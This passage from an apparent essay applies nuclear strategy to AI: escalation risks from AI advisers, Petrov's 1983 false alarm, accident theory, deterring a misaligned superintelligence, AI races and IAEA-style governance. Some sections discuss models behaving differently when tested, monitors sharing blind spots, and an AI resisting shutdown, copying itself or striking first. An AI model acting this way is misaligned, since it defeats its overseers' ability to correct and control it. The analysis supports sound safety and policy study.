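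Biddle thinks the incident could have led to human extinction, but that would have required China to fight over one ship and the fighting to become an all-out nuclear war. The incident still clearly shows how inadvertent escalation can begin. American officers would have thought they were stopping a nuclear shipment, while Beijing would have seen an unprovoked attack. The United States has one of the world's most secure second-strike capabilities, so the confidence Horowitz describes offers little protection when AI enters through routine intelligence work.

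#### Accurate information can mislead too

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that correcting such errors would not be enough. They describe a survey of nearly 3,000 Americans about an imaginary ground war with Iran. The United States could win the war, but could end it sooner by destroying a city with a nuclear weapon. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among respondents told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 27.6 per cent among a separate group told it would kill two million. Slovic calls this "psychic numbing", meaning that beyond a certain point a higher death toll hardly feels any worse.

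The researchers then showed people both options together. Support for killing two million fell to 5.1 per cent, but total support for a strike rose to 40 per cent because the smaller strike now looked moderate. Everyone had accurate casualty figures throughout. Slovic and Lin conclude that making AI more accurate cannot by itself ensure that leaders give human suffering proper weight.

A system that drafts options can influence the choice through the list itself. A model that adds a huge strike to a president's options for the sake of completeness might make a smaller strike more likely, even if it recommends neither. The benchmark's listed answers can also affect what models choose. When its researchers reran some arms-control questions and let the models reject the listed answers, 14 of 24 responses rejected them and proposed cooperation with conditions attached. The survey complicates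 any claim that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons, since nearly a third of its respondents supported destroying a city. But the survey question was very different from the benchmark's, so the figures do not show that people are more willing than models.

### When two sides mean different things by deterrence

A model's summary could also mislead by translating a word too simply. Western writers usually use "deterrence" to mean preventing an attack and "compellence" to mean forcing an adversary to do something. Russian military writers use *sderzhivanie*, the usual translation of "deterrence", more broadly. The political scientist Kristin Ven Bruusgaard has shown that Russian "strategic deterrence" combines nuclear, conventional and non-military tools, continues during a war, and includes some of what Western analysts would call coercion. A Russian officer might therefore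 see a limited strike in the middle of a war as a way to restore deterrence, while NATO would see it as proof that deterrence had failed.

People have made this mistake without AI. But a model trained largely on English text might apply the Western meaning to a Russian statement, and a hurried analyst might never see the original word. The benchmark cannot measure how often this would happen, because all its prompts are in English. Touchent's finding about Japanese is a reason to test the models in Russian and Chinese too, with people who know how each country's armed forces use the terms.

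### What applies without an analogy

Most uses of nuclear concepts for AI depend on a resemblance between an AI project and a weapon, but when leaders use language models in a nuclear crisis, the weapons are real and the states that own them already deter each other. Theories of inadvertent and accidental escalation therefore apply directly, with AI as a new source of mistakes, and so does Schelling's model of the fear of surprise attack. A false report from a language model can raise a leader's estimate of the chance of attack, just as one from a spy or a radar can, and forces that can survive a first strike still give the leader time to check it.

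Theories of deliberate escalation should be applied more carefully when a language model makes the decisions. They explain how governments with something to lose use threats and reputations, but in Payne's tournament only a model's score was at stake. Escalation dominance succeeded there partly because the rules rewarded it. Evidence from such games should be given more weight when a government plans to use the same model, with similar instructions, to advise on a crisis.

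Brinkmanship may give governments a reason to want AI involved in nuclear decision-making. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. A leader who cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war might gain from letting a rival believe that a machine could start one. That would work only while the rival doubted that humans were fully in charge, so a government practising brinkmanship might prefer to keep its promises of human control vague.

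## The 1983 Soviet false alarm, accidents and AI beyond human control

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled an American missile launch, then several more within minutes. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was right, and many people credit him with preventing a nuclear war. His decision has become a standard example in arguments for having a person assess a machine's warning before nuclear weapons are used.

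### What happened on Petrov's shift

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) traces the likely cause to the position of the sun. The satellite was almost 32,000 km up and looked across the edge of the Earth for the hot gas of rising missiles. That night, close to the autumn equinox, it lined up with the sun and the main American missile field, in Montana. High clouds over the field could have reflected sunlight into the sensors, and each new patch of cloud would have looked like another launch. This explanation is an informed guess, but it fits a Soviet commission's reported finding that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

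Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found nothing wrong, but the satellite's visual picture showed no missiles. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives three other reasons for Petrov's judgement. A surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense autumn, a real one would have involved far more than five missiles, and the system had entered service only nine months earlier and was known for false alarms.

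Most of this account comes from Petrov's own interviews and from memoirs, because almost no Soviet documents on such incidents are available. Petrov believed the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat for a system the military had rushed into service.

Historians and security scholars disagree about how close the alarm came to causing a war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Podvig considers a catastrophe "extremely unlikely". The computer had apparently already sent the alarm up the whole chain of command, where officers at three higher levels could also have recognised it as false. If they had all believed it, the leadership would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff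 would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, because Soviet strategy relied on retaliating after an attack. Chatham House also describes the preliminary command as the step that Petrov's report may have prevented.

Podvig's account is more convincing because it explains what would have had to happen after the alarm, though he cannot show that frightened leaders would have followed the procedure. It is less reassuring about the present, because Russia's published doctrine has since 2020 allowed a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch, before anything explodes. Podvig suspects this is partly meant to keep attackers uncertain.

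A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why Petrov's distrust of the system was reasonable. Suppose an officer puts the chance of an attack on any given night at one in 10,000, and the satellites detect 90 per cent of real attacks but also raise a false alarm about once a year. When an alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is real is about 3 per cent. Suppose also that so few missiles would appear in only 1 per cent of real attacks but in half of false alarms. The chance then falls below one in a thousand. If the system gave a false alarm only once a century, the chance would be 77 per cent, or 6 per cent after allowing for the number of missiles. Better warning systems give fewer false alarms, but officers have more reason to believe each one.

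Horowitz worries that states with AI warning systems might remove the watch officers, leaving nobody to judge an alarm false, as Petrov did. This is less likely because armed forces are usually cautious and have good reason not to automate a warning system they cannot validate.

### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some technologies make serious accidents "normal", meaning that they follow from the design and will happen sooner or later. These technologies are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The operators then made the accident worse by cutting the flow of cooling water. Perrow thought adding safety devices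 could make matters worse by adding complexity, and he recommended abandoning both nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

High-reliability theory is more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They attributed this record to backup systems, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a culture in which junior staff could stop an operation and everyone learned from mistakes.

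In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal. He had expected high-reliability theory to do well, but found so many near-accidents that he ended up closer to Perrow's view. In one, in 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed a few miles from the US air base at Thule, in Greenland. The Air Force kept bombers circling near the base's warning radar so that their crews could report whether an attack had destroyed it. If a bomb had exploded in the crash and destroyed the radar, a bomber meant to prevent a misunderstanding would have produced convincing evidence of a Soviet attack.

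The Soviet record supports both theories. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme on the live computer to impress a visiting party official. The computer showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Officers called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. The incident fits Perrow's theory, since a harmless demonstration became a warning of war. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an alert order to about thirty command centres of the missile forces, and all but one recognised the mistake. Podvig concludes that good practices can manage the danger but cannot remove it, and that secrecy makes it harder for nuclear organisations to learn from accidents.

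### Which theory fits AI development

AI systems have much of the complexity Perrow describes. Developers train a model instead of programming its behaviour directly, so they cannot fully predict what it will do in a new situation. When many AI systems react to each other, they can also become tightly coupled. Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes a possible "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated military systems provoke each other faster than people can understand events. He sees no public evidence that governments have done much to prepare for one.

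Training a model is more loosely coupled, because a company can stop a training run, go back to an earlier version or delay a release, and it seldom has to decide within minutes. That gives a disciplined organisation time to catch mistakes. Developers also publish test results and sometimes let outsiders investigate when something goes wrong.

But AI companies lack some of the conditions that make an aircraft carrier reliable. A carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times with aircraft that change slowly, while AI developers replace their models within months. Competition also pushes managers to favour speed over safety. And tests of AI models can be less reliable than aircraft inspections because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the most advanced models can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. Companies could therefore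 draw the wrong lessons about how their models normally behave.

Sagan's problem with backup systems recurs with AI monitors. Three monitors that each miss one dangerous action in ten will all miss only one in a thousand if their mistakes are independent. But copies of the same model with the same blind spot will all miss the same one in ten, and their agreement will make operators more confident than a single monitor would.

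Accident theory also assumes that the machine has no aims of its own. A reactor can fail in surprising ways, but it does not resist being shut down, as a misaligned AI system (one whose goals conflict with those of its makers) might. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so such a system might seek power without any hostility to people. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the neorealist theory of international relations, which holds that states seek power whatever else they want. They cite security incident reports published in 2026 by OpenAI, AISI and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as evidence that current models sometimes knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

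If an accident can create an adversary, strategists' usual question is whether anyone could deter it.

### Whether anyone could deter a misaligned superintelligence

Deterrence by punishment assumes that its target understands the threat, values what is threatened, cannot escape the punishment, and expects to be spared if it complies. Nuclear-armed governments usually meet these conditions. Their leaders can understand a warning, they value their cities, which cannot be moved, and a state that does not attack can usually expect to survive.

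A superintelligence could certainly understand a threat, and it would probably be better than people at judging whether they could carry it out. Bluffing can work between governments that know little about each other's plans, but it would be a poor way to restrain a system that could predict its opponents' actions.

It is harder to say what such a system would value. If it has a goal, it has some reason to avoid destruction, because it could not pursue that goal once destroyed. But losing one copy might not matter to it if other copies would pursue the same goal. It has no population to protect. If its data centres are in or near cities, an attack on them would also kill people.

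People might also be unable to shut down a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect that it could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it switched on. The need for specialised hardware might limit where the most capable version could run, at least at first. Governments could then threaten the data centres it was using, but only as long as they knew which ones they were and still controlled the means to shut them down.

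The promise to spare a system that complies may be the hardest one to make credible. People who discovered that an AI was misaligned would want to retrain it or shut it down, and most would think it irresponsible not to. The system could then expect to lose its goals whether it cooperated or resisted. As Schelling pointed out, someone who expects to be punished anyway has no reason to heed a threat.

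A simple formula shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a system values taking control at V, expects an attempt to succeed with probability w, and gets nothing if it fails. If it submits, people leave it running with probability k, and it values being left running at u. Submitting is better for the system when k × u is greater than w × V. With V at 100, u at 20 and k at one half, it will submit only if its chance of success is below 10 per cent. If it were certain to be left running, that limit would rise to 20 per cent. A superintelligence that was almost sure to win would have no reason to submit unless it valued submission nearly as much as control.

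Deterrence is therefore more plausible for AI systems that are too weak to be confident of success. Denial also works better than punishment. Secure computers, close monitoring and limits on what a system can do all reduce w, even if nobody knows what the system values. They also make success less likely for a system that ignores threats. But if deterrence weakens as AI becomes more capable, the safest time to prevent loss of control is before anyone builds a superintelligence, and competition between states makes it harder to act that early.

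### The third risk in an AI race

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would carry three risks. The first two, that a state loses the race or that the race leads to war, are ones strategists have long feared in arms races. The third, that people lose control of the technology, is new. A state with a decisive advantage in AI could end the rough equality between great powers and put itself at the top of a hierarchy. If the AI escaped control, it might take that position instead, so Rendall and colleagues call any analysis that ignores this possibility "drastically incomplete".

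Racing makes loss of control more likely because powerful AI is faster and easier to build if developers don't make it safe. Racing leaves less time for alignment research, diverts money and staff from it, and makes the leading countries less willing to work on it together. Secrecy also limits public debate about the danger. The least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem called the "unilateralist's curse". If ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them will release it. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though few of them could have built a frontier model.

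Adding loss of control also changes the prisoner's dilemma of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, with its payoffs of 3 each if both states hold back, 2 each if both race, and 4 and 0 if only one does. Suppose that loss of control would be worth −20 to both, and that its probability is 10 per cent if one state races and 15 per cent if both do. One state's expected payoffs are then as follows, with all the added numbers invented:

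| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | −2 |
| It races | 1.6 | −1.3 |

Each state now does best to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and to race if it expects its rival to race. A state that wrongly believes its rival is racing could therefore start a race that neither wants. This supports Rendall and his colleagues' warning that American talk of a race could push China into one.

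Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the risk of misalignment was a reason to race. A country with a large enough lead could slow down at the critical moment and use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the lead became decisive, and that the plan depends on an American government that would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about safety. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power in the United States. Aschenbrenner's argument is sound if the leading country knows how far ahead it is and is willing to give up part of its lead, but fear of losing the race makes both less likely.

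Rendall and colleagues think alignment research could help even if the superpowers agree on nothing, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country that solved part of the alignment problem would have the same reason to share its solution. The comparison is imperfect because a better method of controlling AI may also make AI more useful and so speed up the race, whereas permissive action links don't make warheads more powerful.

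### Bargaining with AI

Even if people lost control of an AI system, war might not follow. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a theory that James Fearon developed to explain wars between states. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two sides dispute resources worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each side can expect 0.4 from fighting, so any deal that gives both more than 0.4 is better for both. Goldstein finds three explanations for why the sides might fight anyway that fit AI particularly well.

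The two sides may disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division of the resources can give both that much. Such disagreement is likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, there has never been a war between people and AI, and the two may reason very differently. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, since many will assume that AI systems can never be more than obedient tools.

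A shift in power can also prevent a deal, even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose the resources are worth 1 a year for ten years, and an AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year but an 80 per cent chance from next year. If people fight now, they can expect 5.6 in total. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 this year and 0.36 in each of the nine later years, or 4.24 in total, because the stronger AI could get the rest by threatening war. The AI could promise to take less, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it was stronger. Disputes over an off-switch or an AI's right to improve itself are especially hard to settle, because any compromise changes the balance of power.

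The third problem is keeping a war limited. Schelling noticed that enemies often respect obvious lines, such as a river or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, without any formal agreement. These lines work partly because each side has something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, so people could offer them little in return for sparing human cities. In Goldstein's example, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same.

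To address these causes, he suggests that governments could measure AI capabilities better, limit how fast they grow, and give AI systems something to lose, perhaps even a territory of their own in Antarctica. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose basic private law rights for AI, because trade creates value and violence destroys it. They consider such rights necessary but "not a panacea". In the deterrence formula, these measures make submission more valuable to the AI. But property and territory would also give it more resources for a fight, which could raise its chance of winning.

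#### Whether each side might strike first

Goldstein points out that the rising side can see a preventive attack coming and strike first. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar security dilemma, in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Both might have reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. In Schelling's model, forces that can survive an attack reduce this fear. But an AI that people had completely shut down could not retaliate, and people who had lost control might never regain it, so each would have much to gain by acting first.

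This mutual fear would probably be strongest while the two sides were roughly equal. Companies routinely switch off today's models, and a weak system could do little to stop them. A vastly superior system would not need to hurry. Goldstein limits his theory in the same way, because he thinks strategic models do not apply to a contest as unequal as one between people and ants. The theory is therefore most useful for a period of rough equality, which might be short and might never come.

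### Whether superintelligence is too vague to plan for

Some sceptics reject the idea of AI as a rival to bargain with. A comment on Goldstein's LessWrong post introducing his paper, *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, compares AI catastrophe to a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. The comparison fits a system far beyond human power better than one that understands offers and still needs human help. It is also a reason to focus on accident prevention, since people protect themselves from natural disasters by preparing for them.

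Fearon's objection is broader. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. He regards the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" as a placeholder. He argues that if superintelligence could do anything physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere. He therefore starts from what such a system could not do. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act as independent agents.

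Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large existential risk or that it is no risk at all. They do not claim that loss of control is certain. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

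The reply gives a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not solve Fearon's practical problem, because a planner still needs to know what to prepare for. Specific failures are easier to plan for than superintelligence. Developers can test whether a model follows instructions when it has a reason not to, whether people can still interrupt it, and whether it behaves the same way when it appears that nobody is watching. These tests don't require a definition of superintelligence, but passing them would not show that a much more capable successor would be safe.

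## The Baruch Plan, the IAEA and international control of AI

If nobody could deter a superintelligence that had escaped human control, governments would have to agree beforehand on who may build one. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed such an agreement for atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs as part of the deal. The proposal failed, but two decades later many countries began to accept a more modest agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Researchers and AI executives now draw on both when they discuss how to control AI.

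### What the United States proposed in 1946

Early that year, Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, asked a group of experts that included Oppenheimer to draft a policy. The result was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes as the most detailed American plan of the period.

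The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspection would not be enough. A refinery can supply a power station or a bomb factory, so inspectors watching national refineries would have to guess what each government intended. The report therefore proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium mines and refineries and do all the dangerous work itself. Anyone else refining uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever reason they gave. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel from the authority, which the report wrongly claimed nobody could use in a bomb. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no state could seize them all if the arrangement collapsed.

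President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations. On 14 June, Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). But he had changed the plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to stop Security Council members from vetoing such penalties. Five days after the speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with his own plan.

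| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership | Mines, refineries and all dangerous plants | Dangerous plants only, with inspection or licensing of private mines and refineries | None |
| Response to violations | Openness and cooperation | Sanctions without a veto | Penalties under each state's own laws, with the veto kept |
| Order of steps | The United States hands over its bombs and plants in phases once the authority exists | A survey of uranium resources comes first and American disarmament last | All states destroy their bombs within three months |

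### Why the plan failed

In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect vetoed it because no control system could work without the Soviet Union. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that negotiations continued until the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, and that the commission was dissolved in 1952.

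Some critics blamed Baruch's terms. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union could bargain only with its secrecy about its scientific progress and its uranium, and that the United States wanted it to give up both secrets before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn, losing little. Baruch also spent much of his effort on the Security Council veto, which Acheson and Wallace thought hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it with or without the Council's approval.

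The Baruch Plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets before the United States disarmed. Let B be the value to the Soviet Union of a working control system, D the harm from revealing its secrets, and c its estimate of the chance that the Americans would go through with disarmament. Joining made sense only if c × B was greater than D. If B were 100 and D were 40, Moscow would have needed to think the chance was above 40 per cent. The Soviet plan had the same flaw in reverse, because the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs first and then trust Moscow. Smaller steps would have required less trust at each stage, but some could not be undone. The United States could have rebuilt a bomb, but the Soviet Union could not have made the locations of its mines secret again.

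Others think the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union doomed the plan whatever its terms. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb to defend Europe against a larger Soviet army, and they expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. But two US government science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which turned out to be about right. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda, and both continued their bomb programmes during the talks.

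Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. This seems right, since even the milder Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have put foreigners in charge of mines on Soviet soil while the Americans still had bombs. But historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and because Baruch's terms were so one-sided, nobody found out how Stalin would have answered a better offer.

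### The bargain that replaced it

In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney writes that ideas about remaking the world order dominated nuclear thinking until about 1960, when deterrence and arms control displaced them. Governments had begun to accept more modest measures before then. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote that technology and check that nobody used it for weapons.

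The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty lets the five keep their weapons in the meantime, whereas Baruch had asked the United States, then the leading state, to give up its bombs eventually.

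The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, because France and China stayed out, as did several countries with active weapons programmes. Most of them joined later. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed this low. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, stress that the superpowers protected states that complied and threatened states that did not.

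### How inspectors account for nuclear material

IAEA safeguards work much like an audit. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check each plant's records against their own measurements. If a plant started with 100 kg of plutonium, received 40 kg and shipped 30 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 107 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, someone may have taken it, or the measurements may be wrong. Seals and cameras help to show whether anyone moved material between visits.

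The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as the amount from which a state might make a first bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. This is practical at a small plant, but at one that processes 8,000 kg a year, a 1 per cent error in measuring the flow would amount to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

An audit also cannot find what a state never declared. Iraq was a treaty member with regular inspections, yet it ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War in 1991. The agency has since offered states an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states can refuse it.

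The agency also cannot punish violators. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear states has the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. A member can also leave the treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb in 2006. Israel and the United States acted on their own authority, not the agency's, when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 over what AI Frontiers describes as long-standing concerns about Iran's ambitions. The five recognised nuclear states let the agency inspect only the civilian facilities they choose to offer.

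### The proposals for AI

When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in 2025 whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, he called for an international institution to govern AI. Two years earlier, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had suggested that superintelligence would need something like the IAEA. An "IAEA for AI" would set safety standards and inspect the companies or states that build the most capable systems. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose a variant that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. States could then agree not to export specialised chips to uncertified jurisdictions.

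Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest an arrangement they call "NPT+". A few leading states would keep advanced AI, agree on norms for using it, stop it from spreading further, and compensate everyone else, for example with access to AI services. As under the NPT, the leading states would not have to accept intrusive inspections of their own work.

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) takes Eisenhower's speech as his model. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to commit to regulating the most capable AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and keeping chips and other essential inputs away from states that stay outside the arrangement.

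Zaidi and Dafoe find that a radical proposal for international control can become official policy when a technology is spectacular enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. They advise supporters of such a proposal to win over "realists", who put national power first, and to expect policymaking to be confused. Groves, for example, guarded atomic secrets fiercely but supported releasing a public account of the Manhattan Project in August 1945, to justify the project's cost and set a limit on what anyone could reveal. He wrongly believed the account would be of little use to the Soviet Union, whose secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation.

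### Where AI differs

Governments owned the first nuclear programmes, but private companies build most advanced AI. A government that signs a treaty on AI must therefore control its own companies first, which is why O'Keefe starts with domestic regulation. NPT+ also depends on companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that firms wanting to sell to excluded countries will try to weaken the rules, and that this pressure grows as the threat seems to fade. After the Cold War, a looser arrangement replaced the strict Western export controls. An international owner on the 1946 model would have to buy or take over the leading companies' most advanced work.

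Private ownership also changes the role of experts. Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded the Federation of American Scientists in November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). McNamara (2024) observes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than those scientists were. Some of these experts have still warned the public loudly, but opponents can more easily question their motives.

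Many writers think AI control will be harder because AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, a disaster that everyone saw and understood. The events of 1946 suggest that such a shock has mixed effects. Hiroshima put international control on the agenda within months, but sixteen months after the bombing the negotiations had failed. The bombing also led the Soviet Union to speed up its own bomb project. An AI disaster might make governments more willing to sign a treaty, or convince them that they need the same capability before their rivals get it.

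The speed of AI progress is a bigger problem for an inspection agency than for the other schemes, because inspectors need a stable definition of what they are looking for. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1970, but a limit on the computing power used to train a model goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit meant to block that ability would have to be 32 times lower after five years. McNamara notes that nuclear non-proliferation took about 25 years to negotiate and put into effect, and that members review the treaty every five years. A certification body could update its standards more often if its member states agreed in advance to accept the changes.

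The schemes also depend on states being able to share the benefits of a technology without sharing its dangers. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report relied on denatured fuel to do this. Atoms for Peace depended on civilian reactors staying civilian, but India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI may be easier to share safely in one respect, because a developer can let foreign customers use a model over the internet without giving them a copy, and can refuse dangerous requests. However, a state that relied on such a service would have to trust the supplier not to spy on it or cut it off, and a large state might prefer to build its own model.

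Chips are harder to divide into safe and dangerous kinds. Emery-Xu and colleagues think an NPT+ would be difficult or impossible if the chips that ordinary economies depend on were also good enough for advanced AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, needs substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. The largest training projects fit that description fairly well, but a finished model may not, because anyone who obtains a copy can run it with far less equipment than its developer needed. An agency might therefore be able to monitor the development of dangerous AI but not its spread.

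#### Inspecting the leaders

The IAEA chiefly inspects states without nuclear weapons, but an IAEA for AI would have to inspect the United States and China, where most of the danger from advanced AI lies. Emery-Xu and colleagues searched the history of arms control for a case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute, and found no clear example. The great powers banned biological weapons in the 1970s, but they had nuclear weapons as a substitute and did not require inspections, and the Soviet Union cheated. The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each side to inspect the other's bases, but left both heavily armed.

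Their conclusion depends partly on how they define a substitute. For example, great powers accept international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but one can dismiss that case by saying that nuclear weapons were a substitute for chemical ones. By that standard, almost no agreement between nuclear states could count as a precedent. The standard is still reasonable for AI, because a government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power will not think anything can substitute for it.

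Emery-Xu and colleagues also reconsider the 1946 idea of a single international owner. If only one body were allowed to build the most advanced AI, inspectors would need to know less about everyone else's work, since any rival project above a certain size would be a violation. But states would have to give up a degree of national control that no great power has ever agreed to give up. They think it is too early to say which kind of regime would be most feasible.

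### What made the treaty possible

Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argued in 2025 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were mutually vulnerable. As Hatz summarises their reasoning, the Soviet Union saw the 1946 Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, so neither expected to gain much from a few more weapons, and both had reason to fear new nuclear states.

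Mutual vulnerability was probably not enough to produce a deal. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, and serious agreement came only after the United States dropped a plan for a nuclear fleet shared with its NATO allies. But the argument explains well why a deal failed when the two powers were unequal and succeeded once they were roughly equal. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar deal on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would be.

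AI has no obvious equivalent of mutual vulnerability. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is the most direct candidate, since it would leave each side's AI projects open to sabotage, but Mazarr does not think the threat of sabotage is credible. Even if it were, neither side would have the kind of security that made the superpowers willing to stop competing for more nuclear weapons. Additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a state can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

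A shared fear of third parties looks more promising. If AI let small groups make biological weapons or attack power grids, the United States and China would both want to keep the most dangerous systems from spreading, even while competing with each other. That would support something like NPT+, but it would not make either country limit its own work on AI.

Only a shared fear of losing control of AI would lead both governments to want a limit. A government that thinks this risk outweighs the gains from racing should prefer a limit on both sides, but if Washington thought so and Beijing did not, only Washington would want one. The superpowers did not disagree in this way about what a hydrogen bomb would do to Moscow or New York. To agree on the danger from AI, both governments would need evidence they trusted, and companies hold much of that evidence.

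### The charge that control protects the leaders

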